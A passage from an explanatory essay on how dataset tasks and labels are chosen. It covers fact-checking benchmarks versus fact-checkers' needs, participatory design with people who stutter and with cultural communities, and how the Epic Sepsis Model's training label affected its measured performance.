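The Central European fact-checkers never used Wikipedia to verify claims and did not consider it credible enough to do so. They treated news reports as background, and the only secondary sources they relied on much were other organisations' fact-checks. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also insisted on primary sources. The two teams recruited separately and the second sample covered five continents, so this preference is unlikely to be limited to one region. However, both samples were small, and the second included only people who could give an interview in English.

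Wikipedia is convenient for research because everyone can use the same collection of text, but it makes finding evidence easier than it is in practice. *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart to FEVER, cites an estimate that 87 per cent of FEVER's claims need only one Wikipedia page. Fact-checkers may have to combine figures from several sources, find a remark in hours of video, or ask an agency for data it has not published.

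Earlier fact-checks are one kind of evidence that suits both dataset designers and users. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that chatbots performed well when they had a curated database of earlier fact-checks, but not reliably with ordinary web search. Such a database could help with claims that politicians keep repeating, but it would help less with new claims that nobody has checked.

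#### The cost of errors

An invented example shows why the scoring rule matters. Suppose two systems each judge 100 claims, all with enough evidence for a verdict. System A gets 80 right and 20 wrong. System B gets 72 right and 3 wrong, and answers "not enough information" for the other 25. A is more accurate, at 80 per cent to B's 72. But if publishing a wrong verdict does ten times as much harm as withholding one unnecessarily, A's errors do 200 units of harm and B's do 55, so a newsroom that cares about its reputation would choose B.

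These mismatches matter when someone treats a high FEVER score as evidence that a system would help fact-checkers. They don't make FEVER a worse test of checking claims against text, which is how Thorne and colleagues presented it. Designers building for other groups, such as readers or people whose posts a platform labels as false, would need to repeat the comparison because those groups might describe different needs.

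### Whether the findings reach dataset designers

User research makes a difference only if the people who define tasks and labels act on it. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) examined 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking. They judged that 56 per cent were vague about how anyone would use the work, and the vague accounts hardly ever named a user. Of the papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81 per cent relied on classification and only 31 per cent included a way to find evidence. One of their examples of vagueness is the introduction to the FEVER paper, which Vlachos co-wrote.

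Some later datasets are closer to what fact-checkers describe. One of these, AVeriTeC, has 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, evidence from the web, and an extra label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence (*ClaimCheck*, 2025). In its 2025 competition, a correct verdict counted only if the system had also found good enough evidence (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). But *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that AVeriTeC and similar benchmarks still assume clean and complete evidence.

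At least one task has been based on findings from interviews. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) reports interviews with four experts about what a good fact-checking article should contain, then defines a task in which a system writes the article from a claim, a verdict and the evidence. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) adopted this task for a competition with about 26,000 training examples. Because the system is given the verdict, fact-checkers still decide it themselves, which is the part of the job they did not want to give up.

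The competition's scoring may still miss what the experts wanted. The main score combines three measures: whether an expert's article supports the generated text, whether the citations are correct, and how much of the supplied evidence the system cites. One of the four experts had complained that AI systems summarise evidence instead of using it to build an argument, but a clear summary with accurate citations could score well on all three measures. In the 2025 study, the researchers' own system beat its rivals on every automatic measure, yet professional fact-checkers found its articles much worse than those written by experts.

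Researchers can apply their findings more directly when they also build the test. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, worked with social workers who observe classrooms in American public schools. The social workers use chatbots to suggest questions for their meetings with teachers. Six of them helped refine a template stating who writes the prompts, what makes a good reflective question, and what every test example must include. A language model then generated test prompts from the template.

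Six experts from the organisation thought aloud as they reviewed a sample of the prompts, and consistently found them more realistic than prompts generated from a two-sentence description and a few examples. The people who had shaped the template came from the same organisation, so the result shows that the prompts fit that organisation's work. Social workers elsewhere might see different problems in the classroom or ask a chatbot for a different kind of help.

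## Giving affected people a say in tasks and labels

Even if a fact-checker explains in an interview why a one-word verdict is useless, the designer can still build a dataset of one-word verdicts. Participatory design tries to change this by letting affected people make some of the decisions. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers helped workers and their unions negotiate with employers over new technology.

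### Who holds which decision

People use "participation" for arrangements that give affected people very different amounts of control. The table sorts these arrangements by who decides the task and the labels.

| Degree | What affected people do | Who settles the task and labels | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | Provide pictures, recordings or clicks | The designer | Wheelchair users photograph the pavements they travel on |
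| Being consulted | Give opinions, often only once | The designer, who may ignore them | The roads department surveys wheelchair users about obstacles |
| Deciding jointly | Draft and approve the rules with the designer | Both together | A panel of wheelchair users and engineers agrees what "passable" means |
| Owning the dataset | Run the project and control access to the data | The affected people | A disabled people's organisation collects and labels the photographs, then licenses them to the city |

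*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scale, running from "consult" through "include" and "collaborate" to "own". At the "include" level, people debate options that somebody else has drafted, which gives them more influence than a survey but less than a joint decision.

The degree of participation can differ between decisions. The city's panel might define "passable" while the roads department alone decides whether to publish the map. Delgado and colleagues therefore ask what is "on the table" in each project, as well as who takes part, why and how. They don't assume that every project should aim for ownership. A wheelchair user may want an accurate map without wanting to run a mapping organisation.

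### More contributors, same task

Suppose the roads department gives cameras to 500 wheelchair users and changes nothing else. The new photographs show kerbs and pavements, but the engineers still grade potholes, so the map still doesn't show where ramps are missing. An annotator might notice that no label fits a missing ramp, but someone with authority over the labels would have to add one.

Large datasets have involved many people without giving them a say in the tasks or labels. Birhane and colleagues report that the creators of ImageNet, a dataset of roughly 14 million pictures, used more than 49,000 crowd workers in 167 countries to filter and check the images. Doubling the number of workers would only have added more checks on the same labels. VizWiz took its pictures and questions from blind people, but its designers decided that sighted workers would answer in a brief phrase.

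In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) point out that being represented in a speech dataset is likewise different from being served by a speech system. They cite critics who use the term "diversity-washing" for superficial inclusion that can hide inequality or bypass a community's consent.

### Annotation guidelines written with people who stutter

Some projects let affected people change the labels. Tang and colleagues, for example, wrote new annotation guidelines with people who stutter. Only one of the team's three researchers, Shaomei Wu, stutters.

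The work had three phases. In the first, from March to June 2025, the team compared the original and revised labels for Sep-28k, the podcast dataset, and interviewed Charan Sridhar and Rong Gong, who both stutter and work on speech AI. The team then drafted guidelines based on these findings, Wu's own experience and the rules of earlier datasets.

In the second phase, Sridhar and Gong tested the draft in online workshops. They and the researchers separately annotated the same five-minute recording, then compared results. When annotations differed, the people who stutter spoke first. Two speech-language pathologists, Jia Bin (who stutters) and Julia Kerrigan (who does not), then annotated two more recordings and discussed their differences with the team.

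The participants could change the five Sep-28k labels but kept them. They rejected the older FluencyBank collection's distinction between a pause within a word and a block before a word, because both feel the same to the speaker. They also chose not to label ordinary disfluencies, to save annotators' time.

The change was in how annotators should apply the labels. In one recording, the speaker seemed to repeat "how" and stretch its first sound, but Sridhar heard a block. He compared a block to a jammed door that you bump into again and again, and a prolongation to a heavy door that you push open slowly. The final guidelines include instructions based on this kind of knowledge.

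| Difficulty | What annotators should do |
|---|---|
| Small blocks are easy to miss | Listen for breathing before and after a sentence |
| A block can sound like a stretched sound | Attend to the airflow, which is continuous in a prolongation and choppy in a block |
| A speaker who meets a block may back up and repeat a word on purpose | Label a block, not a repetition |
| Automatic timestamps skip quiet stretches | Listen outside the marked segments and examine the waveform |
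| One word can contain several kinds of stutter | Attach more than one code |
| A fast repeat of a short word could be a sound or the whole word | Label a word repetition unless only the first sound clearly repeats |

The instruction about timestamps came from Kerrigan. Transcription software marks the stretches where it detects speech, and an annotator who plays only those can miss a very quiet block just outside them. Tang and colleagues similarly warn that developers often trim non-speech audio before training a speech recogniser, which can remove silent blocks. The resulting system may then interrupt people during a block.

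Participants still disagreed on several points after the workshops. Sridhar heard a light block in a run of repeated sounds, but Wu could not hear it even after replaying the clip. Bin was wary of relying on breathing, because people may use it to avoid a stutter. Wu replied that a hidden stutter is still a stutter, which Bin called "the one-million-dollar question". The guidelines keep the advice about breathing, but as a prompt for thought rather than a rule. Wu also proposed replacing majority votes with successive reviews, in which one person annotates a recording and others revise the annotation.

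In the third phase, four people who had contributed recordings reviewed annotations of their own speech. At least two annotators had labelled each person's recordings, and the speakers compared the versions. They were positive about the labels overall, but two found short interjections that every annotator had missed. Tatianna Vassilopoulos said that one annotator's label, "repetitions", accurately described how she sounded, but that she knew she had been having a block. Amina Kobenova was unsure whether "block" fitted a moment when she had managed to say the first part of a word.

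Guidelines alone can't settle such cases. "Repetition" was the right label for Vassilopoulos's speech only if labels should record what a listener hears rather than what happened to the speaker.

Not all of the speakers' suggestions became rules. Adedotun Bello wanted a label for silence, but the published guidelines have none and treat a silent block like any other block. He also suggested a combined code for moments that might be either a block or a prolongation. Kerrigan and another speaker, Benji Schussheim, have since become stewards of the dataset, reviewing and refining the annotations for all speakers.

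On the scale above, this was joint decision-making about labels. The researchers had already decided that the labels would be used for verbatim transcripts, intended transcripts and the detection of stuttering. Only four people took part in the workshops, all of whom had led or organised activities in the stuttering community, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may be wealthier and more technically skilled than most people who stutter.

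### Datasets that communities run

StammerTalk, the Chinese-speaking community that recorded its members' speech, went further by deciding for itself what the dataset was for and what type of transcript to use. Gong, a co-founder of StammerTalk, designed the annotation guidelines. Tang and colleagues report that professional annotators who do not stutter labelled the recordings, and that the annotators' supervisors and one researcher who stutters reviewed the results. A community can own a dataset and hire outsiders to label it, but it then has to check that their labels reflect what it meant.

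Language communities have organised in similar ways. Teleki and colleagues point to Masakhane, in which Africans develop language technology for Africans, and to Te Hiku Media, which develops speech recognition by and for Māori people. Delgado and colleagues describe collectives of African language researchers that design and evaluate systems to reflect their communities' needs. When speakers of a language run a project, they can decide whether it should translate news, transcribe speech or do something no outside laboratory has considered. But researchers who speak a language may want different things from other speakers, such as market traders.

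Ownership also gives a community some control after the data exist. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) notes that Indigenous language projects may exercise this control through licences that state who can use the data and how. A community that only supplied recordings could not set these terms. Some projects add payment. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) describes UbuntuAI, an exploratory proposal that would let African artists build a shared dataset of their work, license it and divide the income.

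### Rubrics for pictures of cultural artefacts

Affected people can also help write the test for a system that somebody else built. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, worked with 10 blind and low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. They wanted to know what makes an AI-generated picture of a culturally important object acceptable. The six objects included a guide cane, an electronic braille notetaker, the mridangam (a drum) and the Chundan Vallam (a racing boat).

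In hour-long online workshops, participants judged generated images and real photographs, explained their reasons and listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned these into yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet all of them to pass. For example, a guide cane must not look like a wooden walking stick, which mostly sighted people use.

For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, overlapped substantially with the participants' version. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display giving "visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. Participants also contributed preferences that factual knowledge could not replace. Braille notetakers can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, but blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille keyboard,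 partly because this supports their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology.

A researcher then applied the rubrics to 50 new images of each object from five image generators. Forty per cent of the guide canes passed, compared with 10 per cent of the mridangams and none of the boats. The team also had GPT-4o apply the rubrics, since nobody can check millions of images by hand. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 78 to 88 per cent of images, depending on the object, but it passed 17 per cent of the boats, all of which the researcher had failed. It was especially poor at judging shapes and arrangements, and matched the researcher only 39 per cent of the time on whether the braille was valid. Participants could therefore shape a rubric and still lose much of their influence when a model applied it.

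Johnson and colleagues say they chose to consult participants rather than share control with them. Participants attended a single workshop, and the researchers decided which criteria to keep. They dropped those that participants disagreed about, such as whether a cane with red reflective tape was acceptable. Most participants could accept the resulting rubric, but the researchers recognise that leaving out disputed points can reproduce the dominant view within a group.

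### How much is usually on the table

Consultation is common even among projects that call themselves participatory. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on AI systems built with participatory methods. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface. Only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 took their input on the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds. None let participants rule out AI as a solution. Project leaders chose who took part in 74 projects, and only 18 projects went back to the same people more than once.

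Mushkani's atlas of 131 participatory AI projects gives a more encouraging picture. Affected people took part in formulating the problem in 85 of them and in governance in 72. Another 57 involved them in evaluation and 37 in data collection, while only 16 did so in model training and 9 in model development. (A project can count at several stages.)

The two studies differ largely because they counted different things. Delgado and colleagues included papers that reported participatory methods, regardless of how much influence people had. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a way for affected people to influence decisions, and left out ordinary user testing. The atlas therefore shows where people take part in ways that can influence decisions, while the review is a better guide to what researchers usually mean by "participation". Neither study is exhaustive. Half of the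 atlas's projects are in North America or Europe, and its searches mainly covered sources in English and German.

### Unpaid work and good publicity

Critics have long worried that participation benefits the organiser more than the participants. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) observe in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that web users already work for machine learning companies, for example when they classify photographs to prove that they are human. Most never agreed to this and receive nothing for it. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that paid annotators often face low and unstable pay. Calling either kind of work "participation" makes it sound as if the workers had a say.

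Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, offering a way to opt out and paying people who contribute. Johnson and colleagues paid £75 per participant in the UK and 500 rupees in India. But payment does not give people influence, because a company could pay workshop participants generously, ignore everything they said and still advertise the product as community-designed.

Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They give the example of cities that require workshops before approving a building project, where experts may hold the workshop but ignore what residents say. Birhane and colleagues cite British colonial administrators in 1920s Africa, who ruled through local chiefs and used the appearance of local participation to claim legitimacy. They also quote Sherry Arnstein, an influential writer on citizen participation, who called participation without a redistribution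 of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

Projects can publish enough detail about participation for outsiders to judge it. Mushkani proposes that each project document the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. A company that ignored what people said in its workshop would struggle to list any decisions they influenced. But disclosure only works if somebody checks it, and Birhane and colleagues warn against treating participation as a substitute for regulation. For example, a panel of loan applicants can improve a lender's dataset without giving rejected applicants any rights.

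### Who takes part, and at what cost

Organisers tend to recruit people who are easy to reach. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, one of whom admitted starting with the people the team could easily contact and leaving out the groups the project was meant to benefit.

How much this matters depends on whether participants are pointing out a fault or expressing a preference. Anyone can check Kerrigan's point about quiet blocks outside the timestamps against the recording, so one well-informed person may be enough to find a fault like that. But eight people from Kerala cannot establish how everyone in the state wants its boats to appear, and a dataset designer who sets a default for millions needs a much broader group.

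Involving broader groups and maintaining longer relationships takes more time and money. Delgado and colleagues' interviewees described pressure to publish quickly, funding that might run out and managers with other priorities. One said that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of involvement, and argued that this was better than nothing. Participants also have limited time. In one project, people could not vote on every allocation of resources, so selected participants trained models to decide for them.

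Two hours of consultation can be better than nothing if somebody uses the results, but worse than nothing if the organiser uses it to legitimise a decision already made. To make good use of limited time, Johnson and colleagues suggest asking community members to check a rubric written by a model and organising full workshops only where the rubric is badly wrong. This would have saved effort on the saree and exposed the problem with the notetaker. But people who correct a draft may accept its overall approach, and Johnson and colleagues found that live discussion brought out preferences that a quick check might miss.

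Participants also disagree with one another, and someone has to decide how to handle it. Johnson and colleagues dropped disputed criteria, while Tang and colleagues treated some differences as legitimate perspectives. Voting would favour the majority, and a long discussion would favour people with time to attend. Letting participants choose the procedure in advance would at least stop the designer from picking the one that gives a convenient result. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 projects and found none in which participants discussed early on how the participation itself should work.

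### Models built for everyone

General-purpose models make it harder to give affected people a say. Suresh and colleagues argue that there is a "participatory ceiling" on how far communities can shape a model intended for almost any use. One reason they give is that a few companies control the largest models and have little incentive to share that control. The other is that participation works best when people discuss a situation they know, and a general-purpose model is not built for any particular situation.

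They classify the preference labels used to train chatbots as consultation, because the developer decides what counts as a good answer and the raters usually only compare answers. Anthropic went somewhat further in Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 US adults voted on principles for a model and could propose their own. Anthropic kept the principles with wide agreement and left out more divisive ones, such as those on whether a model should put individual or collective good first. Participants had no say in what data the model learned from or how anyone would use it.

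Suresh and colleagues contrast two questions for a high-school teacher. One is whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The other is what could go wrong if the school put an AI tutor in the teacher's classroom. The teacher knows far more about the second question.

They therefore propose moving much of the participation away from the general model. In their example, patients' organisations pool recordings of different dialects and accents, adapt a shared speech-to-text model for medical use and draw up tests for known risks. Each clinic then decides with its patients and staff whether to use the tool. Because the organisations share the cost of the data and tests, a small clinic does not have to start from nothing. The people taking part also discuss a use they understand.

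The example is hypothetical, and an adapted model still inherits limitations from its base model. If the base model had learned to skip silent blocks, the patients' organisations might be able to reduce the problem with their own recordings, but they could not make the developer change how it prepares its training data. Suresh and colleagues want developers to remain open to such demands, which again raises the problem of incentives.

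### Whether users end up better off

Delgado and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reason for participation. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The earlier argument about affected people's authority concerned this reason, which doesn't depend on better results. The other is that participation leads to better systems, which evidence could support or undermine.

There is reasonably good evidence that giving affected people a say changes datasets and tests. People who stutter explained how breathing and airflow help to tell one kind of stutter from another, and their explanations became advice to annotators. The rubrics based on Johnson and colleagues' workshops included features that GPT-4o's rubrics had missed, such as the black membrane that gives a mridangam its tone. The workshop rubrics also matched the majority of participants' judgements on more than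 80 per cent of the workshop images, but this is a weak test because the researchers had used those same judgements to write the rubrics.

There is much less evidence that users end up with better systems. Tang and colleagues did not train or test a model on their new labels. Johnson and colleagues measured the faults of existing image generators but did not improve any, and they caution that participants may not benefit directly. All 80 projects reviewed by Delgado and colleagues aimed to improve the user experience, but the review examined how people took part, not whether their experience improved. Mushkani's atlas records influence on decisions but not what happened to users.

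Birhane and colleagues describe how large American companies involved office workers in designing office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Consumers got some benefit from the improved products, but the companies involved workers for the sake of efficiency, and this was unlikely to give the workers more power. A product can therefore improve without any real transfer of control, so it is harder to tell whether later improvements came from shared decisions or just from good advice.

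An experiment could test whether co-designing labels improves a system more than interviewing people who stutter does. Tang and colleagues' wider project has recordings from 51 people who stutter. Researchers could label them three times, using the Sep-28k instructions, guidelines that a designer wrote after interviewing people who stutter, and the co-designed guidelines. They could then train the same model on each set of labels and have other people who stutter try all three versions without knowing which was which. The researchers would count how often each version interrupted a silent block or misread a word. If the second and third versions did equally well, interviews would have been enough to improve the system, and the case for sharing decisions about these labels would rest on people's right to a say.

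## Correcting a system already in use

Even if an experiment proved that one set of labels served people better, systems trained on the old labels would stay in use until somebody replaced them. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, is a well-documented case. Outside researchers criticised the label used to train its first version, the developer released a second version trained on a different label, and researchers have since tested both versions.

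Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in hospital has it, and treatment depends on recognising it early. Epic Systems supplies software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that uses electronic records to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. When a score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, the software alerts the staff. The direct users are the staff, who make decisions about the patients.

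### Onset as the moment staff intervened

To develop the first version, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model at Michigan, pointed out that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, so a model built this way learns to predict only the cases they notice.

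Suppose a man and a woman both develop sepsis at noon. A doctor suspects it in the man and orders antibiotics at three o'clock, but nobody suspects it in the woman until the next morning. Under Epic's label, his sepsis began at three and hers the next day. A model that raises the man's score as soon as the order appears counts as almost exactly on time, while one that raises the woman's score at noon counts as most of a day early. If the staff never recognise her sepsis, the hospital won't bill for it, so the warning will count as a false alarm. A model therefore gets full credit for agreeing with the staff but little or none for noticing sepsis they missed, which is when a warning would help most.

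Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made this worse, because a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score that was supposed to prompt that decision. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem as "label leakage".

### Tests of the first version

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Singh and his colleagues examined 38,455 stays at Michigan's academic hospital and defined sepsis by criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. The model's AU-ROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

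The model flagged 6,971 of the stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

Singh told the University of Michigan that he and Epic defined the onset of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's other prediction tools also scored lower in outside tests than in the company's own.

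Kamran and colleagues then tested whether the model's scores gave clinicians new information. In 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they looked for the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They calculated the model's performance with three different cut-off points for the scores.

| Scores included | AU-ROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
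|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of suspicion as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AU-ROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so a model could score well on the usual measure without warning staff of anything new.

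Reliance on the staff's orders probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the record contains less information of every kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AU-ROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AU-ROC of Epic's model fell further, as one would expect if the model depended partly on doctors' earlier decisions.

### A new label and local training

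In November 2022, Epic released the second version, a different type of model that hospitals can train on their own records. The model's label follows Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Records don't show when a doctor suspected an infection, so researchers infer it from an order for antibiotics together with a culture of blood or another body fluid. They recognise organ failure by a rise of at least two points on a standard scale. The new label still depends on what staff do, but it now also requires a measured change in the patient's condition.

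Three 2026 studies evaluated this second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) follows 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test, with the scores hidden from staff, during 198,494 visits to a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports another silent test, in 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston.

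| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on local records | Yes | Yes | No |
| AU-ROC, using each patient's highest score | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AU-ROC, judging scores throughout the stay | 0.75 to 0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) | 0.84 (within 8 hours) | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches about 60% of cases | 13 to 26% | 20% | 14.5% |

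The second version did better than the first at every site when Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients. It also seems to depend less on the staff's suspicions. When they moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AU-ROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. On the Sepsis-3 label, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they removed scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order, but a drop from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate test. The model may therefore still depend partly on the staff's early suspicions.

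False alarms remain common. At the threshold that Dutta and colleagues found best balanced, the model flagged 21.2 per cent of visits and caught 82.4 per cent of the sepsis cases. About 4,800 of the roughly 42,000 flagged visits involved sepsis.

The evaluations differ most on timing. Taking each patient's highest score mainly shows whether the model identifies the right patients, while judging scores hour by hour also shows whether it does so at the right time. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates a model's performance because it ignores false alarms long before onset in patients with sepsis, and because most patients without sepsis go home within hours, which leaves less time for false alarms. The hour-by-hour test produced about 24 false alerts for every true one.

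Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AU-ROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later, correct one. The model they tested had not been trained locally, and they averaged the results differently from the other two teams, so the low figures may not apply to hospitals that have trained the model on their own patients.

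### Seven hours before onset

An improved label can still fail to match the decision that staff have to make. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians written descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

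A perfectly accurate model that alerted staff at the onset would be seven hours late by these clinicians' standards. Real alerts usually come before the onset. The median was 3.4 hours before in the evaluation by Dutta and colleagues, which would cover about half of the gap. The two studies used different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many correct alerts come after clinicians would want to treat.

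The survey probably makes early treatment look easier than it is. A written case puts the relevant facts on one page, while a doctor on a ward has other patients and incomplete results. In the records that Kamran and colleagues studied, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, although their study used different criteria. If doctors on the wards treat later than they would like, an earlier alert could be valuable.

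But patients do not always need earlier treatment. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* sorted 34,087 patients by how likely they were to have sepsis and to go into shock. About 40 per cent had only possible sepsis. Few of them developed it, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcomes. A model trained on the clinicians' preferred treatment times might recommend antibiotics for many patients like these.

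The corrected label still doesn't give bedside staff everything they need, but moving the onset back by seven hours would not fix that. Staff need to know which patients would be better off if treatment started now. Sepsis-3 records when a patient has met a definition, and the survey records when clinicians would act, but neither measures how much the patient would gain from treatment.

### An outcome nobody recorded

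The first obstacle to a better label is that the outcome it should capture may not be recorded anywhere. Hospital records can show what happened to a patient who got antibiotics at three o'clock, but they cannot show what would have happened if the patient had got them at noon.

The Sepsis-3 label, as researchers compute it, misses untreated sepsis because it requires orders for a culture and antibiotics. If staff never suspect an infection, the patient counts as free of sepsis and a correct warning counts as a false alarm, just as under the old label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation leaves these patients out. They also note that an alert might prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make the alert look correct. This effect was probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the new version was introduced. But all four sites were already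 using alerts from the old version, which may have had the same effect.

The survey of clinicians shows that researchers can sometimes create the missing data, at least for a few cases. Doing so for a whole training set would be expensive. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on about 250,000 visits. If a doctor needed 15 minutes to read each record and decide when treatment should have begun, labeling them all would take 62,500 hours, or roughly 35 years of full-time work.

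The cost of reading clinical notes is becoming a smaller obstacle. CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis* reports that a language model extracted information from the notes of more than 93,000 patients as accurately as physicians who reviewed records by hand. A hospital could have doctors label a few hundred cases, check a language model against those labels, and use it to label the rest. This wouldn't reveal a suspicion that nobody wrote down or show what earlier treatment would have achieved.

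### Old scores and alert thresholds

A new label also makes old numbers hard to interpret. The Michigan hospital had used a score of 6 as the alert threshold for the first version. For the second version, Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 at a hospital in Oregon, 35 at one in Cleveland and 37 at a group of hospitals in Georgia. Staff who knew what a 6 meant have to relearn the scores, and one hospital can't simply use another's threshold.

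Published results are no easier to compare. Dutta and colleagues checked the same scores for the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main purpose | Visits with sepsis | AU-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on the quality of hospital care | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

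Researchers who use the same definition can still label the same data differently. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* applied three readings of Sepsis-3 to one intensive-care database and found between 867 and 2,178 cases, depending on the reading. Choosing the best type of model improved AU-ROC by 1 to 5 per cent when the definition was fixed, while changing the definition of onset could shift AU-ROC by up to 6 per cent.

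None of this justifies keeping a bad label. A hospital can score the old and new models on the same patients against the same definition, as Wong and colleagues did by leaving the first version running in the background. The comparison takes some planning, and the hospital has to set a new threshold from its own data, but existing methods are enough for both.

### Vendors and buyers

Many hospitals could not correct the label themselves. In the local training that Dutta and colleagues describe, Epic determined the model's structure, inputs and technical settings, and the hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on Sepsis-3. Hospitals also choose the threshold and decide who receives the alerts. Local training adapts the model's predictions to local patients but does not change what the model is meant to predict.

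Vendors can change the target, though, and Epic did so the year after the critical evaluation from Michigan. Wong and colleagues report that the second version addressed earlier concerns about method. The timing doesn't prove that the criticism caused the change. Customers took longer to adopt the replacement. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version's release, 95 health care organisations used it in real time, and more than 100 still used the first.

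Buying or building another product doesn't guarantee a different label either. The University of California San Diego introduced its own model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* also used Sepsis-3 and inferred suspicion of infection from a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics.

A flawed label may survive because it suits the buyer, as predicting cost partly suited health systems that wanted to reduce spending. Federal agencies judge American hospitals on sepsis care, and Kamran and colleagues note that one of the measures, SEP-1, encourages early treatment. A hospital may therefore welcome alerts that speed up treatment, even for patients who gain little from it.

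The evidence for this obstacle is weaker than for the others. Singh thought the first version would not help a hospital improve its quality measures, so the old label was bad for the buyer too. Epic then trained the second version on Sepsis-3, although a label designed to please hospital managers would more likely have followed SEP-1. Convenience better explains the original choice, because every hospital records billing codes and when staff ordered antibiotics.

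### Shared labels and reused benchmarks

Researchers have their own reasons to stay with an established label. All three 2026 evaluations use Sepsis-3, as do COMPOSER and Epic's second version. A team that devised a label closer to the bedside decision would have no earlier scores to compare its model with, and readers might suspect the team of picking a label on which its model did well.

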